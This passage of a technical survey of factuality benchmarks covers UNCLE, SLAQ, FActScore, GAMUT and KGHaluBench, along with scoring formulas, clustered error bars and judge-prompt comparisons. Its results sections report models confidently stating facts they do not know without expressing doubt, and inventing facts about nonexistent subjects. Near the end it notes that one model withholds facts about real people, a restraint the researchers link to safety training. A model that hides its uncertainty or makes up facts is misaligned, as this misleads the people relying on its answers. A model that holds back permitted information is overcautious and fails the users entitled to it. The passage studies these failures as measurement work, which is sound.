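|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% |

If a model gets a fact right one time in five, there would thus be a one in three chance that the fact is labeled "unknown". If it gets the more likely "known" label, the model's most probable answer may well be wrong. The model gets no credit for expressing doubt either, though that would be honest for a fact it usually gets wrong.

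There is no natural cutoff for counting a fact as known. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B knew the identifiers of terms in biomedical vocabularies, and counted a term as latent knowledge if one of 50 samples was correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more samples could improve their estimate, and suggest a middle category for facts the model may know.

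Taking more samples would still miss some facts encoded in a model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

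Readers can't use such a fact if the model never writes it down, so "unknown" may still be the right label when grading what models write. The label is harder to defend if asking differently would get the model to state the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they were tested on but often fail to recall them, and that letting a model think before it answers recovers a substantial fraction of the failures. Writing a paragraph might also help recall, if mentioning a film's director makes its designer easier to remember.

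UNCLE's published rates allow an estimate of how often the problem arises. If the rates come from counts pooled over all aspects, nine of the ten models answered between about 5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 25% (GPT-3.5) of their "unknown" aspects correctly in the long answers. Pure guesses at names, dates and masses are unlikely to be right that often. Some of these correct answers may be vague ones that the judge accepted, but many are probably facts that the model partly knew and the probe missed.

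Giving no credit is therefore reasonable for measuring whether a model's doubts match its knowledge, but only as far as the probe is reliable. It also poorly measures how useful the answer is. An evaluator could report these aspects separately, or ask the short-form question another 50 times for just these aspects and relabel the ones the model then gets right.

### Precision and F1@K

Claim-based scores need no probe because they don't reward doubt. *FActScore* averages factual precision, the share of a response's claims that are supported:

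- FActScore of a model = average factual precision over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer

Leaving out refusals affects comparisons between models that decline at different rates. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If every refusal had counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would have dropped from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, cutting ChatGPT's lead by about half.

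F1@K, a formula that appeared in 2024 with the LongFact prompts, adds a penalty for writing too little. Song and colleagues use it for VeriScore. It requires a number K, the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall:

- recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if there are more than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K), or 0 if no claim is supported

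This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with K = 7, where precision is 0.43 and F1@K is 0.57. These figures fit a response with 6 of its 14 claims supported. Its recall is 6/7, which raises F1@K above precision.

The table applies both formulas to possible answers about *V for Vendetta*. It splits the invented answer into six claims, as before, and counts the 133-minute claim as false.

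| Answer | True claims | Precision | F1@K, K = 6 | F1@K, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented answer | 4 of 6 | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| The same without the running time and director | 4 of 4 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Only that the film is in English | 1 of 1 | 100% | 29% | 15% |
| Six true statements about the cast | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| A refusal | none | left out | 0% | 0% |

Precision can be as high for a one-claim answer as for a fuller one. F1@K corrects this by an amount that depends on K. Song and colleagues set K for each domain to the median number of claims per response across all the tested models. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants.

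F1@K counts facts but does not account for which ones are missing. With K = 6, the answer about the cast gets full marks even though it covers none of the six requested aspects.

A fixed list of claims determines K and prevents irrelevant facts from raising recall. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the model receives a list of claims and has to include all of them. K is the length of the list, and recall counts only the listed claims that appear in the response. For the question about *V for Vendetta*, K would be 6 and the answer about the cast would have a recall of zero.

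### GAMUT's structured checklist

In a list of aspects, each item usually has the same weight and is judged only on whether the answer gets it right. GAMUT, which Chen and colleagues first posted in July 2026, has a more elaborate scheme. It describes a complete answer in terms of five types of item, then uses fixed rules to turn each item into pass-or-fail checks.

| Item type | What it describes | Checks it becomes |
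|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as a date | One check |
| Strict list | A set in which every item is required, such as a dish's core ingredients | One check per item |
| Flexible list | A pool of acceptable options, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient | One or two checks for a minimum number, plus further checks for wider coverage |
| Process | Steps in a meaningful order | One check per step, plus one or two for the order |
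| Relationship | A connection or contrast between things | One check for the related thing, plus one for each feature of the connection |

A list or process can also include a general insight, such as that all versions of a dish use red meat, which is checked separately. Apart from simple facts, flexible lists are the most common type and appear in 86% of the questions. Strict lists appear in 49%, processes in 17% and relationships in 6%.

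Every item belongs to one of three tiers. Answer-Critical items must appear in a correct answer, Valuable items improve it meaningfully, and Context items are helpful background. Checks for required content keep the item's tier, while checks for optional content drop one tier. For example, an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one Answer-Critical check for naming at least two of them and a Valuable check for each of the seven. A list with more than seven options gets a few checks with higher thresholds instead of a check for each option, so that minor options don't outweigh the rest.

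This structure exists only while people write and revise the checklist. The judge sees a flat list of checks because, Chen and colleagues argue, judges are more consistent on narrow questions than when they have to weigh coverage, order and importance at once. For each check, the judge returns one of four verdicts: meets, partially meets, missing or contradicts. The score of a tier is:

- tier score = (meets + 0.5 × partially meets − 2 × contradicts) ÷ (meets + partially meets + missing + 2 × contradicts)

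Each word stands for the number of checks with that verdict. A contradiction takes away two points and also counts as two checks in the denominator, which keeps the tier score between −1 and 1. The tiers then combine as follows:

- GAMUT score = 0.6 × Answer-Critical + 0.3 × Valuable + 0.1 × Context

If a question has no checks in a tier, the other tiers share its weight. In the example with seven dishes, an answer that names two of them scores 1 in the Answer-Critical tier and 2/7 in the Valuable tier. If there were no other checks, its overall score would be (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/7) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.76.

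The tiers serve roughly the same purpose as Jafari and colleagues' importance weights, but use three levels instead of a separate rating for each fact. An average question has 5.9 Answer-Critical checks, 5.8 Valuable ones and 3.5 Context ones, so an Answer-Critical check is worth about twice as much as a Valuable one. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that an answer covering only the Answer-Critical content would get roughly a passing score.

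### What the penalty does

We can apply the tier formula to the invented answer by treating its six aspects as checks in a single tier. The answer meets the checks for language and designer, partially meets the one for producers because it omits Grant Hill, and omits the format and the award. If the judge considers 133 minutes a contradiction, the score is (2 + 0.5 − 2) ÷ (2 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 0.5/7, or about 0.07. If the judge accepts it, the score is 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

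| Score | 133 minutes wrong | 133 minutes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| UNCLE, factual accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| UNCLE, expression accuracy | 67% | 83% |
| FActScore's precision | 67% | 83% |
| F1@K, K = 6 | 67% | 83% |
| GAMUT, one tier | 0.07 | 0.58 |

A one-minute difference changes the tier score by half a point, far more than it changes any of the other scores. Six checks is also close to the average size of an Answer-Critical tier, so one disputed verdict of this kind could change the total for a full GAMUT question by about 0.3. Chen and colleagues seem to have anticipated the problem, because they instruct the judge not to treat trivial rounding as a contradiction. In their prompt's example, an engine displacement of 268.5 cubic inches meets a check that requires 269. A judge following this rule would probably accept 133 minutes.

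GAMUT's rules would also treat the producers as a strict list, with one check for each of the four names. The answer would meet three checks and miss one. Its score would be 3/10 (0.30) with the running time counted as a contradiction and 6/9 (0.67) without it.

The penalty also changes when a model should guess. Suppose the judge accepts the running time, and the model is deciding whether to name a distribution format. If it leaves the format out, the tier score stays at 0.58. A correct answer raises the score to 0.75, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.21, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model has more than about a 69% chance of being right. Under UNCLE's rules, a wrong guess scores the same as silence, since both count as incorrect. UNCLE discourages guessing by rewarding expressions of doubt, whereas in GAMUT the sentence about the awards scores no higher than leaving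 them out.

### GAMUT's results

The penalty for contradictions affects how models rank. Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of the checks and contradicted 8.7%, while GPT-4o met 29.7% and contradicted 3.4%. GPT-4o had a slightly higher GAMUT score, 34.2% against 33.0%. If contradictions had counted the same as omissions, Qwen would have been well ahead. Whether GPT-4o's answers are really better depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one, and GAMUT's factor of two is a judgment.

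Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the 14 models, 58.7%. It covered the essential content better than the less important content, scoring 63.9% on the Answer-Critical tier, 51.9% on Valuable and 45.1% on Context. Omissions were far more common than contradictions for every model, and ranged from 28.5% of the checks for Gemini 3 Flash to 68.3% for Llama 3.2 11B.

Part of the difficulty is recognizing what is in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions to name their subject, every model's score rose by 7 to 22 points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 73.7%. The rewritten questions are closer to a question about a named film.

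The scores also depend on the judge. As a judge, Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A GAMUT score of 60% from one judge may therefore be equivalent to 52% from another, even when the two judges mostly agree on the ranking.

### Averaging over aspects or over entities

A benchmark has to combine the results for hundreds of entities. It can pool all the aspects and compute one ratio, or compute a score for each entity and average those. Suppose a model gets three of six aspects right for a film and both of two aspects right for a disease. Pooling gives 5/8, or 62.5%, while averaging the entity scores gives 75%.

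Pooling the verdicts gives more weight to entities with more aspects. In UNCLE, the average disease has nearly five long-form questions and the average film just over three, so a typical disease counts for more than a typical film. Averaging by entity gives each entity equal weight, which suits an evaluator who wants to know how well a model does on a typical entity.

Averaging by entity works badly for factual accuracy, however. A paragraph that expresses doubt about five aspects and gets the sixth right has a factual accuracy of 100%, based on one statement, and would count as much as a paragraph with six definite statements. A paragraph that expresses doubt about everything has no factual accuracy score, because it makes no definite statements. For F1@K, the average of the scores for individual responses generally differs from the score computed from average precision and average recall.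 *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* specifies that it calculates each metric for every response and then averages.

Yang and colleagues call expression accuracy a micro-average, which means pooling. The figures for nine models are consistent with that, but GPT-4's long-form figures are not. They imply that 73.9% of all aspects were both known and correct but only 71.8% were correct, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if the unknown-to-uncertain rate is 0.6% instead of the printed 6.00%, so the decimal point may be misplaced. The printed rate is the highest in the long-form comparison, and relying on it would be unwise.

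### Error bars when aspects belong together

A model's score on a finite set of entities estimates how it would do on others like them. The usual measure of the estimate's precision is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate. But this formula for the standard error assumes that the individual scores are independent.

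Verdicts about the same entity are correlated. A model trained on many texts about *V for Vendetta* is likely to name both its designer and its producers correctly, and a model that confuses two people with the same name may get every aspect of a biography wrong. Twenty verdicts about one film therefore provide less information than one verdict about each of twenty films.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. With entities as the clusters and n as the total number of aspects, the formula is:

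- clustered standard error = √(SE² + sum ÷ n²)

SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every pair of different aspects of the same entity, counted in both orders. Each pair contributes (score of one − overall average) × (score of the other − overall average). If a model averages 70% overall but gets everything about one film wrong, each pair from that film adds 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the scores within entities are unrelated, positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

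The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On two other tests, the ratios were 1.1 and 1.9.

A simpler formula gives an idea of what to expect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the design effect from survey research:

- design effect = 1 + ρ × (average cluster size − 1)

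Here ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster, and the variance of the average grows by this factor. UNCLE has 76 diseases with about 25 aspects each, or 1,900 in all. For a model that scores 70%, the ordinary 95% interval would be about ±2 points. If ρ were 0.3, a value invented for this example, the design effect would be 8.2 and the interval nearly ±6 points. Even modest correlations matter with clusters of this size. The cluster should be the entity rather than the paragraph, since one disease has several paragraphs in the benchmark. GAMUT largely avoids the problem by computing one score for each question before averaging.

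Factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy need a different method because their denominators change with the model's answers. An evaluator can bootstrap each metric by drawing 76 diseases at random from the 76, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the metric from all the aspects of the drawn diseases. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the metric varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters in this way, where a cluster here would be a disease with all its aspects.

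These methods need enough entities. *GYROval* mentions a common minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. UNCLE has enough diseases to meet this minimum, but a subset such as rare diseases might not. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas, including the clustered one, can fail on small evaluations, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

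When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises analyzing the difference between their scores on each question. Some films are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and the differences remove this shared variation. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were independent. The differences still need clustering by entity. Pairing scores this way works for expression accuracy, which includes every aspect for every model, but not directly for the known-to-correct rate, since the models know different aspects.

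When more models are compared, some differences will look real by chance. UNCLE's ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still find about two differences on average. *evalci* adjusts for the number of pairs, while *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the models' scores at once, including when questions are clustered.

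## What has the method shown about language models?

UNCLE and SLAQ both ask models for the same facts in a paragraph and one at a time. Their main findings are that, in a paragraph, models almost never express doubt about aspects they don't know and get fewer facts right than in separate answers. Both studies tested models that were small or are now old.

### Doubt about unknown aspects

Yang and colleagues tested ten models on UNCLE: four they class as closed (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat) and six open ones. The table shows the results for paragraphs. The last column is an estimate of how many aspects each model didn't know, calculated from the published rates.

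| Model | Known-to-correct rate | Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Uncertain accuracy | Unknown aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 0.97% | 8.3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.5% | 0.83% | 29.2% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.9% | 2.08% | 32.3% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 87.2% | 6.00% | 13.8% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.4% | 0.79% | 40.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2 72B | 84.7% | 2.78% | 44.3% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.4% | 1.87% | 37.2% | 27% |
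| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 1.12% | 41.2% | 38% |
| Qwen2 7B | 79.9% | 4.00% | 57.8% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 2.16% | 46.7% | 42% |

The models correctly stated most of what they knew, but each expressed doubt about less than 10% of what it didn't know, although every prompt included an instruction to do so. The highest reported rate, GPT-4's 6%, is probably a misprint for 0.6%. Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about roughly one in 90 of the aspects it didn't know.

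The paper is inconsistent about how closed and open models compare. According to one passage, closed models express doubt less often but more accurately. In the table, however, uncertain accuracy is 37% to 58% for the open models and 8% to 32% for the closed ones, and the introduction is consistent with the table. The published rates imply that both groups expressed doubt about only a few percent of all aspects, with no clear difference between them.

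The open models' higher uncertain accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they judge their own knowledge better, because a model that knows less would score higher even if it expressed doubt at random. For Qwen2 7B, about 51% of random doubts would have concerned unknown aspects, and the actual figure was 57.8%. Llama 3 70B did best against this baseline, with 40% against 23%, but it expressed doubt so rarely that the figure means little. Seven other models were only 3 to 12 points above the baseline, GPT-4 was about level with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well below it, so the models' few doubts were also poorly placed.

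Asking about one aspect at a time didn't help much, as unknown-to-uncertain rates were still only 0.5% to 5.4%. Going by the published rates, the open models expressed doubt two to five times as often as in paragraphs, but mostly about aspects they knew. Uncertain accuracy fell for five of the six open models. The closed models' figures for short questions are inconsistent. GPT-3.5's rates imply that it expressed doubt about 4.7% of all aspects despite knowing them, but its known-to-correct rate allows at most 2%.

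All ten models had a known-to-correct rate 1 to 11 points higher on short questions than in paragraphs. Some of this gap comes from the design, because the short-form test repeats the question that defined what the model knew, and only paragraphs lose credit for omissions.

### Training models to express doubt

Yang and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B express doubt more often. They trained each model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate example answers. In the second, called direct preference optimization, it learned to prefer the better of two answers. None of the examples came from UNCLE, and they were of two kinds:

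- **Short examples:** The model answered a trivia question ten times. If all ten answers were correct, the researchers trained it to give the answer, and otherwise to say that it didn't know.
- **Long examples:** The researchers split a paragraph by the model into claims and checked them. In the preferred version, the correct claims stayed and the false ones became expressions of doubt. In the version to avoid, the false claims stayed and the correct ones became doubts.

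The researchers trained separate versions of each model on short examples, on long examples, and on a mixture that was 70% long examples. The table shows how the long-example and mixture versions did on UNCLE's paragraphs. The last three columns give estimates, based on the published rates, of what happened to every 100 aspects.

| Model and training | Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Known-to-correct rate | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
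|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 1.12% | 81.6% | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 34.2% | 65.7% | 45 | 32 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, long | 40.7% | 57.6% | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 2.16% | 78.9% | 52 | 46 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 43.1% | 61.2% | 38 | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B, long | 37.8% | 62.2% | 39 | 34 | 26 |

After training on long examples, Llama expressed doubt about 40.7% of unknown aspects, up from 1.12%, but the share of known aspects it answered correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. As a result, expression accuracy, which combines the two rates, rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%.

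The exchange looks worse for a reader, because the trained Llama made about 19 fewer correct statements per 100 aspects and only about 6 fewer errors. Its factual accuracy fell from 58.0% to 51.5%, although one might expect the statements that a more cautious model still makes to be more reliable. Omissions may explain part of the fall, since UNCLE counts them as incorrect. Mixed training worked better, particularly for Mistral, where it removed about 17 errors and about 13 correct statements. Mistral's expression accuracy rose from 46.9% to 53.7%, the largest gain on paragraphs for either model.

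Some of the loss on known aspects may come from a mismatch between the training and the test. The short examples train a model to admit ignorance unless it gets a question right ten times out of ten, while UNCLE counts an aspect as known after one correct reply in five. If a model gets a fact right 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong, and the model is then trained to say that it doesn't know. The same fact would almost certainly count as known in UNCLE, so the model would lose points for expressing doubt. The long examples have a similar problem, because a single false claim is enough for the training to replace it with doubt.

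Prompting alone was harder to control. When the prompt included ten example answers that expressed doubt, the share of unknown aspects that Llama expressed doubt about in paragraphs rose to 12.5%, but the share of known aspects it answered correctly fell to 75.8%. On short questions, prompting with examples made it express doubt about 86.2% of unknown aspects but answer only 23.4% of known ones correctly. Having the model revise its own draft lowered expression accuracy in paragraphs for both models.

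Training on paragraphs carried over to short answers better than the reverse. After training on paragraphs, Llama expressed doubt about 71.3% of unknown aspects in short answers. After training on short answers, it expressed doubt about only 13.4% of unknown aspects in paragraphs, and Mistral about 10.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that paragraphs are harder because they contain several aspects to be unsure about, and that training on them therefore prepares a model for short answers.

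In an aspect-by-aspect comparison of the two formats before training, Llama was definite in both formats on 91.8% of aspects, and Mistral on 84.5%. The corresponding figures after training are hard to use because they conflict with the published rates. By these figures, the Llama trained on short examples expressed doubt on 43.5% of aspects in paragraphs, but its published rates imply about 11%.

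### The same facts alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* uses SLAQ's 600 topics, with five facts each, to test whether a model that gets a fact right in a short answer also gets it right in a long one, or vice versa. For example, the long question about the Punic Wars asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed into Italy with.

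The researchers tested 16 versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most got 30% to 50% of the facts right in each format. All but the two smallest models did better when each question was asked separately.

For nearly every model, the two answers matched for 73% to 78% of the facts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. If a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one answer and to 264–241 AD in the other, the answers match because both are wrong (the war lasted from 264 to 241 BCE). This definition helps the researchers separate two kinds of failure. A model that is wrong in both formats probably doesn't know the fact, while one that is right only when asked about the fact on its own knows it but failed to use it in the longer answer.

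A high rate of matching can therefore come from ignorance. A model that got every fact wrong in both formats would match 100% of the time. The researchers address this with a second score, signed alignment, which gives a fact 1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ, and then takes the average. The two scores together give the shares:

- right in both formats = (matching + signed alignment) ÷ 2
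- wrong in both formats = (matching − signed alignment) ÷ 2

Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. If two models both had 75% matching, one at the top of this range would be right in both formats on 37% of the facts and wrong in both on 38%, while one at the bottom would be right in both on 12% and wrong in both on 63%.

Because matching rates varied little between models, the researchers conclude that this level of consistency is built into modern language models and doesn't improve with size. Their data can't support such a broad claim, since the largest model had only 12 billion parameters. The matching rate can also stay the same while models improve, because facts that were wrong in both formats can become right in both.

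In four of the Qwen models, the researchers switched off one network component at a time to identify the smallest set needed to produce each answer. The sets for the short and long answers overlapped more when both answers were right than when only one was (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 means identical sets). A simple classifier using several such measures could tell the two groups apart with 76% to 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. However, when only one answer is right, the two answers usually contain different words, so part of the difference may come from producing those words rather than from recalling the same fact in a different way.

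### Why does accuracy fall from the first fact to the fifth?

In SLAQ's long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. But the later facts might be harder, or the growing length of the answer might cause errors.

The order of the facts was not random. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the five questions for each topic after reading the article, and it may have started with the most prominent facts and moved on to details. Comparing accuracy on the first to fifth questions when each is asked alone, or shuffling the order of the requests, could test this, but the paper reports neither.

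Its other results suggest that difficulty plays some part. Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right when asked about each one alone. If all five facts were equally hard, most models would also score in this range on the first fact alone, slightly below their score on it within a five-part answer. That would be surprising, since the longer format generally made models less accurate, so the first facts were probably easier.

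There is better evidence that factual precision falls as answers get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects in 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They split each text into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google Search. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 for biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

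They then tested three explanations for the decline in biographies. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, they introduced an error into the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5% after the altered sentence and 92.0% after the original. Across all the sentences after the first, precision was slightly higher with the error (91.2%) than without it (90.8%).

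The second explanation was that a long preceding text makes it harder to stay accurate. The researchers asked for a section on the person's early life, of varying length, followed by 200 words on the person's career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%. It also stayed steady when the first section was about personal life.

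The third explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then less reliable ones. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single topic, such as early life. In the other, it wrote 400 words split between two topics, which required fewer facts about each. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair tested, by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career, for instance, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one.

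Given these results, length probably doesn't explain most of SLAQ's decline. Precision fell by only 4 points over several hundred words in Zhao and colleagues' study, while SLAQ's accuracy fell by 21 points over five facts, and its prompt asked for concise answers. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than those in SLAQ, though, and smaller models may lose track of a long request more easily. Facts exhaustion can't directly explain the decline, because SLAQ's models couldn't choose which facts to cover. But if o3-mini listed the most prominent facts first, the order of the questions would have had a similar effect.

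Results on other tasks suggest that position can matter too. *REST* (2025) gave reasoning models several problems in one prompt and found higher accuracy on the earlier ones. Overall accuracy was also better when the problems were arranged from easy to hard than from hard to easy. The problems were the same in both arrangements, so their difficulty alone can't explain that difference. One reason may be that the models reasoned at great length about hard problems that came early. That wouldn't apply to the SLAQ models that answer without reasoning first.

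Amit and colleagues, who used tasks with computable answers, also saw accuracy decline as the output grew longer, but they found a larger role for earlier errors than Zhao and colleagues did. They edited the letters a model had already written while translating a DNA sequence, then had it produce the next letter. Corrupting correct letters made the next one less accurate, and fixing wrong letters improved accuracy by a smaller amount. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th letter. The two studies may disagree because Zhao and colleagues altered a single sentence, whereas this experiment could corrupt much of the output. A DNA translation also repeats one simple rule, unlike facts about a person, so a model may copy the pattern of its earlier mistakes.

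SLAQ also reports that correct and incorrect facts come in runs. After four correct facts, the next was correct 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three errors, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. The paper describes this as momentum, in which each answer influences the next.

But differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the topics are easy and half are hard, a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, and no answer affects another. Four correct facts in a row almost always come from an easy topic, so the fifth is right about 60% of the time. After three errors in a row, the topic is probably hard, and the next fact is right about 24% of the time. SLAQ deliberately combines popular and obscure topics, and its models also differ in ability.

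Zhao and colleagues used a measure that largely avoids this problem, because it compares each claim with the average for its own biography. They found a correlation of only about 0.1 between the errors of neighboring claims, and almost none between claims further apart.

### Newer models

Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no study that ran UNCLE or SLAQ on models released that year, or that otherwise asked those models for the same preset aspects both in a paragraph and one at a time. It is therefore unknown whether current models still fail to disclose gaps in their knowledge in paragraphs as often as the models UNCLE tested, or whether their accuracy still drops as much in paragraphs as it did in SLAQ.

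KGHaluBench is the closest test with preset aspects. Robertson and colleagues ran it on 25 models, the newest from 2025. The benchmark first identifies responses that decline to answer, then removes responses that seem to describe the wrong thing, and checks the three named aspects only in the rest. An omitted aspect counts as incorrect.

| Model | Declined to answer | Incorrect aspects in checked responses |
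|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 37.7% |

Some of these models expressed uncertainty much more often than those in UNCLE. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer almost half the questions, although the prompt did not ask it to express uncertainty. But these refusals applied to whole questions, often about obscure subjects, so they don't show whether a model marks uncertain aspects when it does write a paragraph. Even among the larger closed models, about 40% of the checked responses had exactly one incorrect aspect and another 19% had two or three, and a reader would have had no easy way to tell which aspects were wrong.

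Tests on 2026 models give the model more choice over which facts to include. Chen and colleagues hide GAMUT's checklist from the models, and *Beyond Questions* asks models to list every fact they know about an entity. In September and October 2026, *Beyond Questions* tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and checked their lists against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per entity. No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts (recall). Precision reached 82.7% for GPT-5 Nano, but its recall was only 8.9%. GPT-5.4 had the best balance, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall.

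Newer models sometimes make up facts about subjects that don't exist. The researchers included 100 invented subjects, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, and instructed models to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of the invented subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training makes it hold back information about people. An empty list may therefore mean that a model withheld information, not that it lacked it, and asking about each property separately would help to distinguish the two.

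## Is it more accurate than grading the whole response?

Whether it is more accurate depends on which text the grader splits. In Zhang's comparison, a judge that split the reference into facts was better than a whole-response judge at recognizing incomplete answers, while a judge that split the candidate answer was worse. Grading by preset aspects is like splitting the reference, so this result is encouraging for that method. But Zhang used artificial answers and a strict standard of completeness.

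The argument for grading each aspect separately is that a judge answers several narrow questions more reliably than one broad one. For example, it can check whether an answer gives the running time of *V for Vendetta* as 132 minutes without deciding how serious an error would be. Separate verdicts also show where the errors are and allow partial credit.

Grading the whole response takes less text, because the judge writes one verdict instead of six. It also provides context, whereas a judge that sees only isolated claims can't tell what "it" refers to or notice an omission. Yang and colleagues' judge has some of both advantages because it reads the whole paragraph but gives a verdict on each aspect.

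### Four prompts for the same judge

Zhang compared four designs in which the judge gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer in a single prompt. The judge returns one label: supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. The designs differ in what the judge has to do before it decides:

- Candidate-side: list the claims in the candidate answer and check each one against the reference.
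- Whole-response: apply a rubric, or set of written criteria, that covers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to stylistic bias, without splitting the answer.
- Reference-side: list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate answer covers each one.
- Two-sided: make and check both lists.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three existing datasets and gave every question two candidate answers, making 400 rows per dataset. One answer is always a word-for-word copy of the reference, labeled "supported", and the other depends on the dataset.

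| Dataset | Type of question | Other candidate answer | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Invites a common misconception | The misconception | Unsupported |
| ASQA | Ambiguous, with an answer for each reading | The first half of those answers | Partially supported |
| QAMPARI | Has a list of answers | The first half of the list | Partially supported |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged the rows with all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them with two. The table shows how often their labels agreed with Zhang's on ASQA, where the designs differed most.

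| Judge | Candidate-side | Whole-response | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run | not run |

Splitting the candidate answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the whole-response rubric and used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric but used 28% to 29% more tokens.

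A judge that called every answer supported would score 50% on ASQA, and GPT-4.1 did little better when it split the candidate answer. It accepted nearly all the copies but recognized only 16% of the half answers as partial. It recognized 46.5% of the half answers with the whole-response rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

### Why the direction matters

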